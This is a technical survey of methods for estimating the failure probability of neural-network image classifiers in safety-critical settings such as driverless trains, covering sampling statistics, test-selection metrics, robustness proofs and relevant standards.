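| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | This fails if the estimate of r is too large |
| In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing (the weakest) | The classifier may be wrong throughout an empty cell |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Changes in lighting, for example, need not be |
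| The estimates for different cells are independent | Neighbouring weights depend on the same recorded points |

The fourth assumption is the hardest to justify because it uses the classifier's own predictions to decide which label is correct. If the classifier labels every point in an empty cell green when the right answer is red, the vote makes green the correct label and the estimated error rate is zero. Consistent errors are therefore harder to detect than erratic ones. Dong and colleagues call the assumption strong if there are regions where the classifier performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions, though the engineer would have to find them first.

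A more cautious engineer could set the error rate of every empty cell to 1. The sum then includes the full weight of the empty cells, which corresponds to u, the probability of falling outside all the balls, in the earlier bound p ≤ u + a + b. This removes the fourth assumption, but the result is useful only if the empty cells have very little weight. Filling all 62,500 cells would take at least that many labelled points, over twice the 30,000 tests that the rule of three requires for a target of 0.0001.

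### Why points and pictures give opposite results

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to three sets of points on the unit square and to two collections of pictures.

| Data | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Second set of points (sparse) | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Third set of points (dense) | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.0365 |
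| CIFAR-10 | 0.0854 | 0.2344 |

In the running example, the estimate is about a quarter of the test error. If the test points follow the operational profile, both numbers estimate the same quantity, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. With 1,000 test points, for example, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.0049 would make 18 or more errors in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests.

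Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the stability of these classifiers. They also note that errors occur mainly near the boundary between the colours, where inputs are common in the running example. This explains why the estimate is higher than the plain average over all cells (0.0030), but not why it is so far below the test error.

Voting in empty cells is a likely cause of the gap, because it hides any error that fills a whole cell. This would explain why the gap in the table is almost tenfold for the sparse data, where the boundary is least certain, and much smaller for the dense data. The ordinary test error is therefore the safer figure for the running example.

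According to the published code, *ReAsDL*, the classifiers for the points were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The results for points are therefore also not direct evidence about neural networks.

For pictures, the estimate is above the test error rather than below it, because the method examines different inputs. The pixel space has far too many cells to examine, so the method uses only balls around recorded pictures, where a label is available. This leaves no empty cells where an error could be missed. The method then adds random perturbations that the ordinary test pictures don't have. A normally trained network mislabels many of these perturbed pictures, which raises the estimate.

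The perturbations are large. When Dong and colleagues repeated the experiments, they used a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Noise spread evenly up to 0.1 typically changes every colour value of every pixel by about 0.06, or 15 of the 255 brightness steps. The CIFAR-10 estimate is therefore closer to an error rate under heavy noise than to one for ordinary photographs, and it probably overstates p for a good camera in daylight.

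The estimate also leaves out inputs outside the balls. By the earlier calculation for MNIST, even balls of radius 0.3 around 5,000 test digits contain at most about 0.06% of the profile. The estimate therefore bounds p only if the classifier does equally well on the rest of the profile.

### An upper bound that is too tight

For the running example, the published results give a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence. The bound equals the mean plus 1.96 times the number in the variance column. But the formula uses the square root of the variance, 0.002, which would raise the bound to 0.0088. In the manuscript accepted in 2022, Dong and colleagues include the square root in the formula but report the same three numbers.

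Most likely, the column contains standard deviations under the wrong heading, and the printed bound follows from the formula. The variance formula supports this. With 62,500 cells, each with a weight of about 0.000016, and 100 random points per cell, uncertainty about the error rates would contribute a variance below 10⁻⁹. For the total variance to reach 0.000004, the estimated weights would have to be wrong by several times their own size.

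Even so, the bound is far too tight to use in a safety case, because it depends on errors in different cells being independent. The wide bell curves make neighbouring weights too high or too low together. If the weights near the colour boundary were all 5% too low, the estimate of p would be too low by about 0.00024, which is 60 times the printed standard deviation. The bound also leaves out wrong votes in empty cells, and the test error of 0.0180 is well above both 0.0049 and 0.0088.

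### More runs for each label

Dong and colleagues describe the method as follows: "we enlarge the test set with more test cases around the 'seeds'". A seed is an original data point, and each new case takes its seed's label, so one label is enough to judge thousands of perturbed copies. The method can also reveal weak inputs among the correctly classified seeds, which an ordinary test would count as successes.

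The method increases the number of times the network must be run. For the points, the calculation took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for all 62,500 cells. For pictures, the method uses multilevel splitting to estimate rare failures. The example command for MNIST in the published code specifies 10,000 samples and 250 random steps, so one round of splitting for one ball takes 2.5 million runs. On CIFAR-10, each ball took 6.74 seconds, so 30,000 balls would take 56 hours, whereas running a network once on each of 30,000 pictures would take 30 seconds at 1,000 runs per second.

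Computing time usually costs less than labels, so this can be a good trade. But an assessor cannot count perturbed copies toward the 30,000 independent inputs, because they are not new draws from the operational profile.

### Underwater and on the ground

To apply the model to pictures, Dong and colleagues first compress them with a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each picture to a few numbers and can reconstruct an approximate picture from them. They used eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They estimate the operational profile in this smaller space and use the density at each compressed picture as its weight. They then reconstruct the pictures, choose k of them at random, estimate the error rate in a ball around each one, and calculate

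p ≈ (w₁λ₁ + … + wₖλₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

This requires a seventh assumption, that the uncertainty in the individual weights and error rates is negligible compared with the uncertainty from examining only k balls.

The weighting seems to count the profile twice. If the recorded pictures follow the profile, common scenes already appear more often among the k pictures, and the weights increase their influence again. Suppose 90% of the pictures show common scenes with an error rate of 1%, and 10% show rare scenes with an error rate of 20%. The correct average is 0.029. If the density is nine times as high for the common scenes, the formula gives 0.012. An engineer could avoid this by taking the plain average over randomly chosen recorded pictures, or by weighting only to correct for known differences between the recorded data and the profile.

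Dong and colleagues also report the plain average, which they describe as the result for a profile in which all inputs are equally likely. For the normally trained MNIST network, the weighted estimate was much lower than the plain one, so the choice between them matters. The two were closer for CIFAR-10.

Reconstruction may also lose details that matter for safety. Dong and colleagues report that their autoencoder kept the essential features of the objects and blurred the less important background. For a train, that background might include a person far down the track, so the engineer would have to check that the autoencoder preserves small obstacles.

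They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and uses a neural network to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. In a hazard analysis, they traced how a misclassified object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment. A fault tree, which combines the probabilities of component failures into the probability of a system failure, can then convert a limit on the vehicle's failure probability into a limit for the classifier. They proposed to base the vehicle's limit on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but noted that these data may be lacking. The case study therefore shows how to estimate p without establishing that p is low enough.

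Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle, as it had for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it also raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. The estimate improved only because it weights noisy images heavily, so an engineer whose camera produces little noise might do better with the normally trained network.

The trade-off was worse on a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the network's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and labels objects, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability when it costs this much accuracy. They summarise the relationship as

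reliability = generalisability × robustness

This makes sense if the first factor is the probability that the classifier is right on a new input, and the second is the probability that it stays right after a small perturbation. If we treat average precision roughly as the first probability, the second network would have a reliability of only 0.81 even if it were perfectly robust. The first network would be more reliable as long as it stayed right on more than about 83% of perturbed inputs.

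The same approach has spread beyond classifiers. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* estimates the reliability of robot controllers from formal proofs about their networks, whereas the image experiments relied on sampling.

### Classes taken from inside the network

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen, deals with obstacle detection for freight trains with no staff on board. It groups the inputs into equivalence classes according to how the network processes them. Two pictures belong to the same class if a continuous path of pictures leads from one to the other without changing the network's output. The analysis finds such paths by following small changes through the layers. A class can therefore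 extend much further than a perturbation ball in any direction that leaves the output unchanged.

These classes describe the network rather than the track, so a path along which the output stays at "no obstacle" could lead from an empty track to one with a person on it. Peleska and colleagues therefore distinguish classes in which the network is right from those in which it misses an obstacle or reports one that isn't there, and they allow for undiscovered classes. Their bound on the probability of a missed obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all known classes with missed obstacles, the probability that a picture belongs to an undiscovered class, and a margin for estimation error. Unlike the vote in empty cells, this bound counts the unknown part of the profile as failure.

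The statistical test uses batches of randomly selected pictures. Every batch must include at least one picture from each known class, and if one falls short, the engineer increases the batch size. With w batches, an average miss rate of p̄ and a standard deviation of s between batches, the upper limit is

p̄ + t · s / √w

where t comes from Student's distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s.

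Peleska and colleagues illustrate the test with invented numbers, because no public collection of real railway obstacles existed. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes for each kind of error, which makes 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. If each kind of error occurs in 2% of pictures, each class has a probability of about 0.00012.

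A given class turns up about once in 8,250 pictures, so collecting at least one picture from each of the 330 classes takes about 53,000 pictures on average. Ten batches of that size contain 530,000 pictures. With a miss rate of 2%, they would typically give an upper limit of about 2.1% with 99.9% confidence. A plain random sample would need only about 187,000 pictures to limit the margin to 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence. Covering every class therefore requires a larger test, but it gives the engineer evidence that the test exercised all the known ways in which the network fails, which a plain sample might not provide.

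Peleska and colleagues can accept a miss rate of around 4% for a single network because their design doesn't rely on one network alone. It has three subsystems, each with two channels, and the train continues only if all three subsystems agree. They calculate that this design, using only cameras, could keep dangerous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour on freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They limit the speed because they lack published failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains.

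This reduces the amount of testing far more than local robustness does, but it depends on the channels failing independently. If three networks each miss 4% of obstacles independently, all three miss the same obstacle 0.0064% of the time. If fog hides 1% of obstacles from all the cameras at once, the joint miss rate is at least 1%, however many networks are used. Separately trained networks also tend to share failures, as the experiments with transferred perturbations showed. An engineer who relies on this design therefore has to test the channels together on the same obstacles. By the rule of three, showing that the joint miss rate is at most 0.0064% would take about 47,000 independent encounters without a joint miss.

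## Choosing a smaller test set by measured instability

A camera on a train records many more pictures than people have time to label. An engineer can still run the network on all of them, perturb each one and count how often the answer changes. The pictures with unstable answers are natural candidates for labelling. Whether choosing them saves work depends on what the labels are for. A developer wants examples of errors to correct, while an assessor wants an estimate of p, the failure probability per input.

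### Hard pictures overstate the error rate

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 unlabelled pictures from the operational profile, and random perturbations often change the classifier's answer for 1,000 of them. The classifier mislabels 200 of these unstable pictures (20%) and 9 of the 9,000 stable ones (0.1%), so p is 2.09%. The engineer doesn't know these error counts and can label only 200 pictures.

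Labelling 200 random pictures would reveal about four errors, while labelling 200 unstable ones would reveal about 40. The unstable pictures are far better for a developer, but an assessor who used them to estimate the classifier's overall error rate would get 20%, almost ten times the true figure.

A mixed sample can serve both aims if the engineer weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. With 100 labels for each group, an unstable picture has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and represents 10 pictures, while a stable one represents 90. On average, the engineer finds 20 errors in the unstable sample and 0.1 in the stable sample. The weighted total is 20 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 209 errors in 10,000 pictures, which is correct. Without weights, the same sample would give an error rate of about 10% instead of 2.09%.

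Weighting works only if every picture has some chance of selection. If the engineer labels only the 200 pictures with the highest instability scores, she cannot use those labels to estimate how many errors are among the other 9,800.

### How each score ranks a picture

The cheapest scores use the percentages that the network outputs with its labels. DeepGini, whose formula Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) give in *MetaSel*, squares the percentages and subtracts their sum from 1:

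DeepGini = 1 − (P₁² + P₂² + … )

Outputs of 50%, 30% and 20% give a score of 0.62, and outputs of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.04. The margin score uses only the first label's lead over the second, which is 20 percentage points in the first example and 97 in the second. Both scores need only one run per picture, but they measure confidence rather than stability, and pictures that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence rank near the bottom.

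Other scores estimate how close a picture is to the decision boundary, for example by measuring the distance at which an attack first changes the answer. DATIS instead finds the picture's nearest labelled training pictures in one of the network's internal layers and gives closer ones more weight. If 30% of the weight is on the network's answer and 60% is on a rival label, the score is 0.6/0.3 = 2. A high score means that the training data are evidence for a different answer.

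Another way to measure instability is to alter the network instead of the picture. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) does this without access to the network's weights. It trains a stand-in model to imitate the network's answers, then creates altered copies of the stand-in, for example by adding noise to its weights. An input on which 90 of 100 copies change their answer gets a high rank. A sequential test stops the runs for an input once the evidence is clear. The method ranks adversarial inputs, and it relies on the stand-in having nearly the same decision boundary as the real network.

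Surprise scores compare the network's internal values for a new input with those for the training inputs. The best-known version, DSA, compares the distance to the nearest training input of the same class with the distance to other classes. Neuron coverage instead measures how many of the network's units a whole test set has activated, and the engineer adds pictures that activate units the set has not yet activated.

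### Good at finding errors, bad at counting them

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing test inputs. They tested 13 networks on handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and images for steering a car, with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. They used both ordinary test sets and sets with shifted data, such as corrupted or attacked inputs. The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings.

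| Selection method | Errors found with 125 labels | Gap between estimated and true accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (DSA) | 105 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 35.9 |
| Random | 16 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 13.8 |

The best method for finding errors gave the worst estimate of accuracy, because the classifier misclassified about 84% of the inputs that method chose. Random selection gave the best estimate on average, ahead of four methods designed for estimation. The type of shift made little difference to the ranking of the methods.

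One of those four, DeepEST, deliberately looks for errors, and its estimate was off by 22.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selects too many misclassified inputs. However, they calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs and mention no weights to correct for the selection, so the poor result may come from the missing correction rather than the sampling. Even the random estimate is far too coarse for a safety target of 0.0001, since an error of two percentage points is 200 times the target.

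A count of errors can also exaggerate how much a developer has learned. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors. Retraining on one group raised accuracy on that group by 67 to 87 percentage points on average, but by only 16 to 32 on other groups, so the groups seem to have different causes. For one film-review network, DSA found about 119 errors in two or three groups. A method that mixes uncertain familiar inputs with random unfamiliar ones found only 31 errors, but in seven or eight groups. Those 31 errors would probably be more useful for repairing the network.

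### Combining closeness to the boundary with surprise

A picture can be far from the decision boundary and still be unlike anything in the training data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two scores in a method called DuFP. For each class, DuFP finds the smallest radius r around the new input that includes a fixed proportion of that class's training inputs, using distances in an internal layer with d dimensions. It estimates the density of the class at that point as proportional to 1/r^d.

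The ambiguity score compares the strongest rival class with the class that the network chose. If both classes have equally many training inputs, it is

(r_chosen / r_rival)^d

The atypicality score is the inverse of the chosen class's density, so it is proportional to r_chosen^d. In two dimensions, an input at distance 1 from its chosen class and 2 from the rival has an ambiguity of 0.25. An input at distances 5 and 10 has the same ambiguity but is 25 times as atypical. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and ranks inputs by a weighted average of the two.

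Li and colleagues measured how early in a ranking the errors appear, using the average percentage of faults detected. A random order scores about 50%. If the classifier gets a fifth of the inputs wrong, a perfect order scores 90%, because it puts those inputs first, on average a tenth of the way down the list. DuFP had the best score in 14 of 18 settings and the second best in the other four. The next table gives their average results for three image collections: clothing, CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

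| Method | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted pictures | Half of the pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 85.7% | 72.8% | 62.7% |
| Margin | 83.3% | 70.9% | 50.6% |
| CertPri (based on adversarial robustness) | 81.3% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| PRIMA (mutates pictures and network) | 79.3% | 67.8% | 58.1% |
| Surprise (DSA by class) | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Neuron coverage (most units activated first) | 48.4% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

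Of these methods, CertPri and PRIMA come closest to choosing pictures by measured instability. On ordinary and corrupted pictures, neither did better on average than the margin, which needs only one run of the network and a subtraction. PRIMA did better when half the pictures were attacked, probably because an attack can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. These results give little evidence that the extra computation for measuring instability improves the ranking of ordinary test pictures.

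The results for surprise conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, where DSA was in the best group in 21 of 22 settings. This may be partly because Li and colleagues turned the surprise values into a coverage measure and chose inputs that increased coverage, rather than ranking inputs by surprise directly. But Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also compared DSA with nine other existing methods, and it was not the strongest in any of 92 combinations of network and budget. DSA's large lead therefore needs confirmation before an engineer relies on it.

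### Using the network's earlier version

Developers often fine-tune a trained network by continuing its training on a smaller set of pictures from the place where it will work. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues propose MetaSel, a method that uses the disagreement between the old and new versions. Where the two differ, fine-tuning has moved the decision boundary, and errors are more likely. The idea resembles a mutation score, except that the developer already has the altered copy of the network.

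A small additional network learns to predict whether the fine-tuned network is wrong about a picture. Its inputs are both versions' class scores, the differences between those scores, whether their predicted labels agree, and a measure of how familiar the picture is to each version. It is trained on the labelled pictures from fine-tuning and on old test pictures that look enough like the new ones.

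Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested 68 fine-tuned networks on artificially corrupted pictures, with budgets of 1% to 10% of the test set. They report MetaSel's improvement as the share it closed of the gap between the best other method and a perfect selection. If the best other method filled 80% of the available places with errors and MetaSel filled 86%, the improvement would be 30%. At medium corruption, the average improvement was 28% to 33%, depending on the budget.

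This comparison is demanding because they picked the best rival separately for each case, which an engineer could not do in advance. But all the shifts were simulated, and a real move from one railway to another may change the pictures in other ways. The better MetaSel finds errors, the less its selection resembles the operational profile. In the same medium-corruption tests, it filled at least 61% of the available places with errors, so the raw error rate of its selection would give almost no information about p.

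### Why neuron coverage is a poor guide

In ordinary software, coverage is evidence about the tests because behaviour follows the structure of the code. *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) describes how engineers derive tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code run. If all tests pass but some code never runs, a requirement is missing, the code does something unnecessary or the test set is incomplete.

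A neural network has no complete list of requirements, and the link between one unit's activity and the network's behaviour is indirect. In the two-unit network from the discussion of verification, for example, the input (0.6, 0.4) activates both units and gets the label "stop". If any value above zero counts as active, this one test achieves full coverage. The input (0.6, 0.24) activates the same two units but gets the label "proceed", and an engineer who added inputs only to raise coverage would have no reason to try it.

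*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 works and found mostly discouraging results. One early study found no significant correlation between coverage and the error rate on natural inputs, and attributed the success of high-coverage tests to how their generators produced adversarial inputs. Other studies found only a weak relationship between coverage and robustness. Coverage tends to rise with the number of classes in a test set, especially when there are few classes, so it partly measures variety.

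Zhang and colleagues found an exception on the steering task, where the network outputs an angle. Neuron coverage exposed about 66 errors there, the most of any applicable method, compared with 38 for random selection. Ashmore and Banks see other uses for coverage, such as comparing a training set with a test set or monitoring a network in service. None of this makes high coverage evidence that p is low.

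### Spending labels where the uncertainty is

Stratified sampling uses an instability score without giving up an unbiased estimate. The engineer sorts the unlabelled pictures into groups, called strata, and labels a random sample from each. If stratum h contains a share W_h of the pictures and has an observed error rate p̂_h, the estimate is

p̂ = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …

For a large pool of pictures, its variance is

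V = W₁² · p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² · p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

where n_h is the number of labels in the stratum and p_h its true error rate. The variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h)). A stratum therefore deserves many labels if it is large or if its results vary a lot. A stable stratum in which nearly every answer is right needs few labels for its size.

In the opening example, the product is 0.9 × 0.0316 = 0.028 for the stable pictures and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for the unstable ones. Of 1,000 labels, the stable pictures should get about 416 and the unstable ones 584. The standard deviation of the estimate is then 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 4,400 labels to be as precise, so stratification saves more than three quarters of the labelling.

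The engineer has to guess the error rates before choosing these numbers, perhaps from a small pilot sample. A bad guess or a bad instability score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the score is unrelated to errors, both strata have the same error rate, and the engineer gains nothing by sorting the pictures.

A more serious problem is that a stable stratum may produce no errors. With 416 labels and an error rate of 0.1%, this happens about two thirds of the time. If the engineer puts an observed error rate of zero into the variance formula, the stratum appears to contribute no uncertainty. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as 0.72%, which would add 0.65 percentage points to p.

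This limits the savings for strict targets. Suppose the engineer labels n₁ stable and n₂ unstable pictures and finds no errors. The 95% bound then allows any error rates for which

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ ≤ 3

In the worst case, all the errors are in the stratum with the fewest labels for its size. To keep p below 0.0001 whichever stratum that is, the engineer needs 27,000 labels for the stable 90% of pictures and 3,000 for the unstable 10%, which is again 30,000 in total. Fewer labels would be enough only with separate evidence that the classifier is rarely wrong on stable pictures. Stability itself is not such evidence, since the classifier's "proceed" for picture C was stable but wrong.

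Importance sampling gives each picture its own chance of selection instead of sorting pictures into groups. If the engineer draws picture i with probability q_i from a pool of N pictures, an error on it counts as 1/(N · q_i) errors. The estimate is the average of these values over n draws, and its variance is

V = (1/n) · [ (sum of 1/q_i over all misclassified pictures) / N² − p² ]

The variance is low when misclassified pictures have a high chance of selection. But a single picture that the classifier gets wrong with stable, high confidence can badly distort the estimate. With N = 10,000 and q_i = 1/1,000,000, such an error counts as 100, so drawing it once in 1,000 draws raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. An engineer can prevent this by making half of the draws uniformly at random. Each picture then has at least half the chance it would have in a uniform sample, so no error counts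 as more than two.

### Choosing conditions instead of pictures

An engineer can also look for conditions that are missing from a test set. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) borrows this approach from software testing, where a good test is one likely to reveal a defect. The engineer picks a measure of data quality, adds pictures until the test set reaches a target value, and checks whether performance falls on the new pictures. The engineer can then repeat these steps with another measure.

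One of their measures checks whether the test set includes combinations of conditions such as weather and lighting. Some combinations, such as sun with snow and a rainbow, are so rare that the engineer has to judge whether they are worth collecting. Sahu and Carlan applied the process to a stop-sign classifier and to a network that marks railway track. Measured performance fell on both enlarged test sets, which they take as a sign that the new data contain critical cases. That inference is reasonable if the new pictures are realistic, but unrealistically noisy pictures would also lower performance. The enlarged sets are also unsuitable for estimating p, because difficult conditions are more common in them than in use.

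The number of combinations grows quickly. With three kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each absent or at one of five strengths, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One has no change, 15 have a single change, 75 have two and 125 have three. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) run only the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predict the results for the other 125.

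Arif and colleagues train a random forest on the results for single changes and pairs of changes, rather than multiplying the accuracies for single changes. Multiplication would work if the changes acted independently and the network were always right on unchanged pictures. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would then give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. But real changes interact, and multiplication counts a network's errors on unchanged pictures more than once.

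They tested this on four image tasks and one language task. Testing all 216 combinations on 10,000 pictures takes 2.16 million runs of the network. Skipping the triples saves 58% of these runs. Stopping each test once its accuracy settles raised the saving to 62–83% on the image tasks. They report an overall saving of 60–80% and an error of less than 7% in the aggregate predictions. The predictions were less accurate in the cases that matter most, those with all three changes at strength 3 or higher, where the predicted average accuracy was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points.

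The direction of these errors matters for safety. A random forest predicts averages of results in its training data, so its prediction for a triple can't be lower than the lowest result among the single changes and pairs. If three severe changes together do more damage than any pair, the forest will overestimate the network's robustness. Arif and colleagues define the error as predicted minus actual robustness, so an overestimate is positive, but their text calls positive errors pessimistic. They recommend running some triples when strong interactions are likely, and doing so improved the predictions in their experiments.

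The method saves computing time but does not reduce labelling work, because every test reuses the same labelled pictures. It also assumes that an expert has chosen realistic changes that preserve the correct label. The aggregate figure gives every combination equal weight, so a mild blur counts as much as a severe blur in darkness with strong zoom. To turn the predictions into a failure probability, an engineer would have to weight each combination by how often it occurs on the line.

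## What standards and safety cases accept as robustness evidence

An engineer has to persuade an assessor to accept robustness evidence, and assessors work from standards. Several standards and one European law now call for such evidence, but none specifies how many tests it may replace.

The most specific standard is ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of techniques. In part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) explain how to prove robustness with formal methods, such as the verifiers described earlier. Their example of a local property is that a picture of a car must keep its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. One drawback they name is that the guarantees for a tested picture "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". They also describe proofs as complementary to other methods, which gives an engineer no basis for dropping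 tests.

Part 2 limits stability requirements to inputs for which the expected behaviour is regular, and it defines sensitivity as a counterpart to stability. A network should ignore noise but respond to a change that carries information, such as a person in dark clothes appearing on the track. (A note in the published text has this backwards. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the change is informative, while the 2022 draft had it responding.)

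Part 3, which will cover statistical methods, is still a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). The table lists it alongside the EU's AI Act and the main documents for road vehicles and aviation.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it contributes on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in August 2023 | How to state and prove robustness properties |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft; ISO/IEC voting closed on 28 April 2026 | How to assess them statistically |
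| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | How to build an assurance argument |
| ISO/TR 4804, automated driving | Published in 2020, replaced by ISO/TS 5083 in 2025 | Equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing |
| Concept paper of the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Non-binding guidance from March 2024 | Verification that the trained model is stable |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties phased in later | An "appropriate level" of robustness |

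ISO/TR 4804 comes closest to permitting fewer tests. But engineers can usually only believe that a system behaves the same way throughout an equivalence class of inputs, which Cheng and Yan call "believed equivalence". Robustness certificates prove that a classifier's output stays the same within a ball around a given input, but these balls contain almost none of the images that cameras capture in use.

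ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to collect evidence in four phases, from choosing an AI approach to verifying the finished system. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify AI safety requirements that a developer has to fulfil. The developer therefore has to decide how much robustness is enough and defend that choice.

EASA's guidance is more demanding in one respect, because it asks for stability across the whole range of intended operating conditions. Robustness proofs around selected test images cannot show that. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that a more formal aviation standard, ED-324, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025.

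Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, but not directly to products under EU rail, vehicle and aviation law. For those products, the Act leaves its requirements to be added to each sector's own rules. Railway standards currently offer little guidance. Thomas and Conrad note that EN 50716, the 2023 railway software standard, mentions AI without explaining how to certify it.

### Where a proof fits in a safety argument

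The University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems includes an entry by Grese and Pasareanu in *Verification of the learned model*. They recommend using verifiers to check local and targeted robustness, and to find how far a single input value can change before the classifier's answer changes. Their example of targeted robustness is a proof that small input changes cannot switch a driver's predicted reaction time from "fast" to "slow".

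For the railway signal, an engineer could use such proofs as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Camera noise does not make the classifier read a "stop" signal as "proceed" |
| Evidence | For each of 500 correctly labelled "stop" pictures, a verifier proved that "proceed" does not occur within an L∞ distance of 0.03 |
| Assumptions | Noise changes no pixel by more than 0.03; the lamp stays recognisable throughout each ball; the train runs the verified network with the same arithmetic |
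| Doubt | The next picture will not be one of the 500 |

The first assumption is easy to violate, since even the mild sensor noise considered earlier changes some pixels by more than that.

If the 500 pictures are independent draws from all "stop" pictures in use, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of future ones lack the proved property. But even without the proofs, 500 correct answers give the same confidence that at most 0.6% of "stop" signals are misread, and those pictures contained the camera's ordinary noise. The proofs become useful if the noise gets worse in service, for example as the sensor ages. They support an additional claim but don't reduce the number of tests needed for the original one.

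Grese and Pasareanu acknowledge that local proofs cover only small regions around individual points. To cover larger regions, they suggest DeepSafe, a tool that groups the recorded inputs into clusters that share a label, then verifies a ball around the centre of each cluster. During operation, a monitor could check whether a new input lies in one of these "safe regions" and accept the network's output only if it does.

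This approach suits a network with a few inputs, such as distance and speed. With camera images, nearly every input would probably fall outside the regions, so the monitor would reject it. Also, because the clusters come from recorded data, a verified ball could contain an unrecorded input with a different correct label.

A complete argument needs many such fragments. Zeller and Schnitzer mention a pedestrian detector whose published safety case follows York's method. The argument was huge even though the detector was meant for very restricted conditions, and they found it unclear whether the argument was complete.

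### The safe.trAIn project

Between January 2022 and March 2025, Siemens Mobility and 16 partners tried to build such an argument for a driverless regional train that had to detect people and large objects on the track. *Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), the final report on Siemens Mobility's part of the project, describes a review of more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. There was too little experience with most of them to recommend how to apply them at a given safety integrity level. The project therefore started from EN 50129, the established railway standard for safety cases, and added material on AI.

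The target was to miss at most 1% of dangerous obstacles, which corresponds to SIL 2. The project measured misses per encounter because regional trains meet such obstacles less than once a year. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support the target. If that rate is per train, one train would need more than 300 years of normal service to collect them. The project instead used staged encounters with dummies at a test site in Berlin, and synthetic images. This target requires a manageable number of tests, but it is hard to show that staged and synthetic encounters represent real ones.

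The component-level argument was organised around a "landscape" of 22 AI safety concerns, one of which is lack of robustness. For each concern, engineers derive goals for the specific system, turn these into requirements that are either met or not met, and collect evidence. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, work through this for the network that marks the track in camera pictures. They divide robustness into three goals:

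- **Deliberate attacks.** Experts approve an argument that attacks are not relevant to this system.
- **Known conditions.** The network performs well enough under sensor noise, difficult light, dust or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes.
- **Unknown conditions.** A separate search finds no further weaknesses.

The safety argument excludes attacks because the risk analysis rated them as very unlikely. This is legitimate as long as they stay unlikely. With attacks excluded, the argument does not require worst-case proofs for individual pixels.

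Engineers simulate each known condition by altering real pictures, then compare the network's average performance with a threshold. They measure performance by the same overlap ratio as the Siemens search for harmful combinations. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, who should consider how likely and how severe each condition is.

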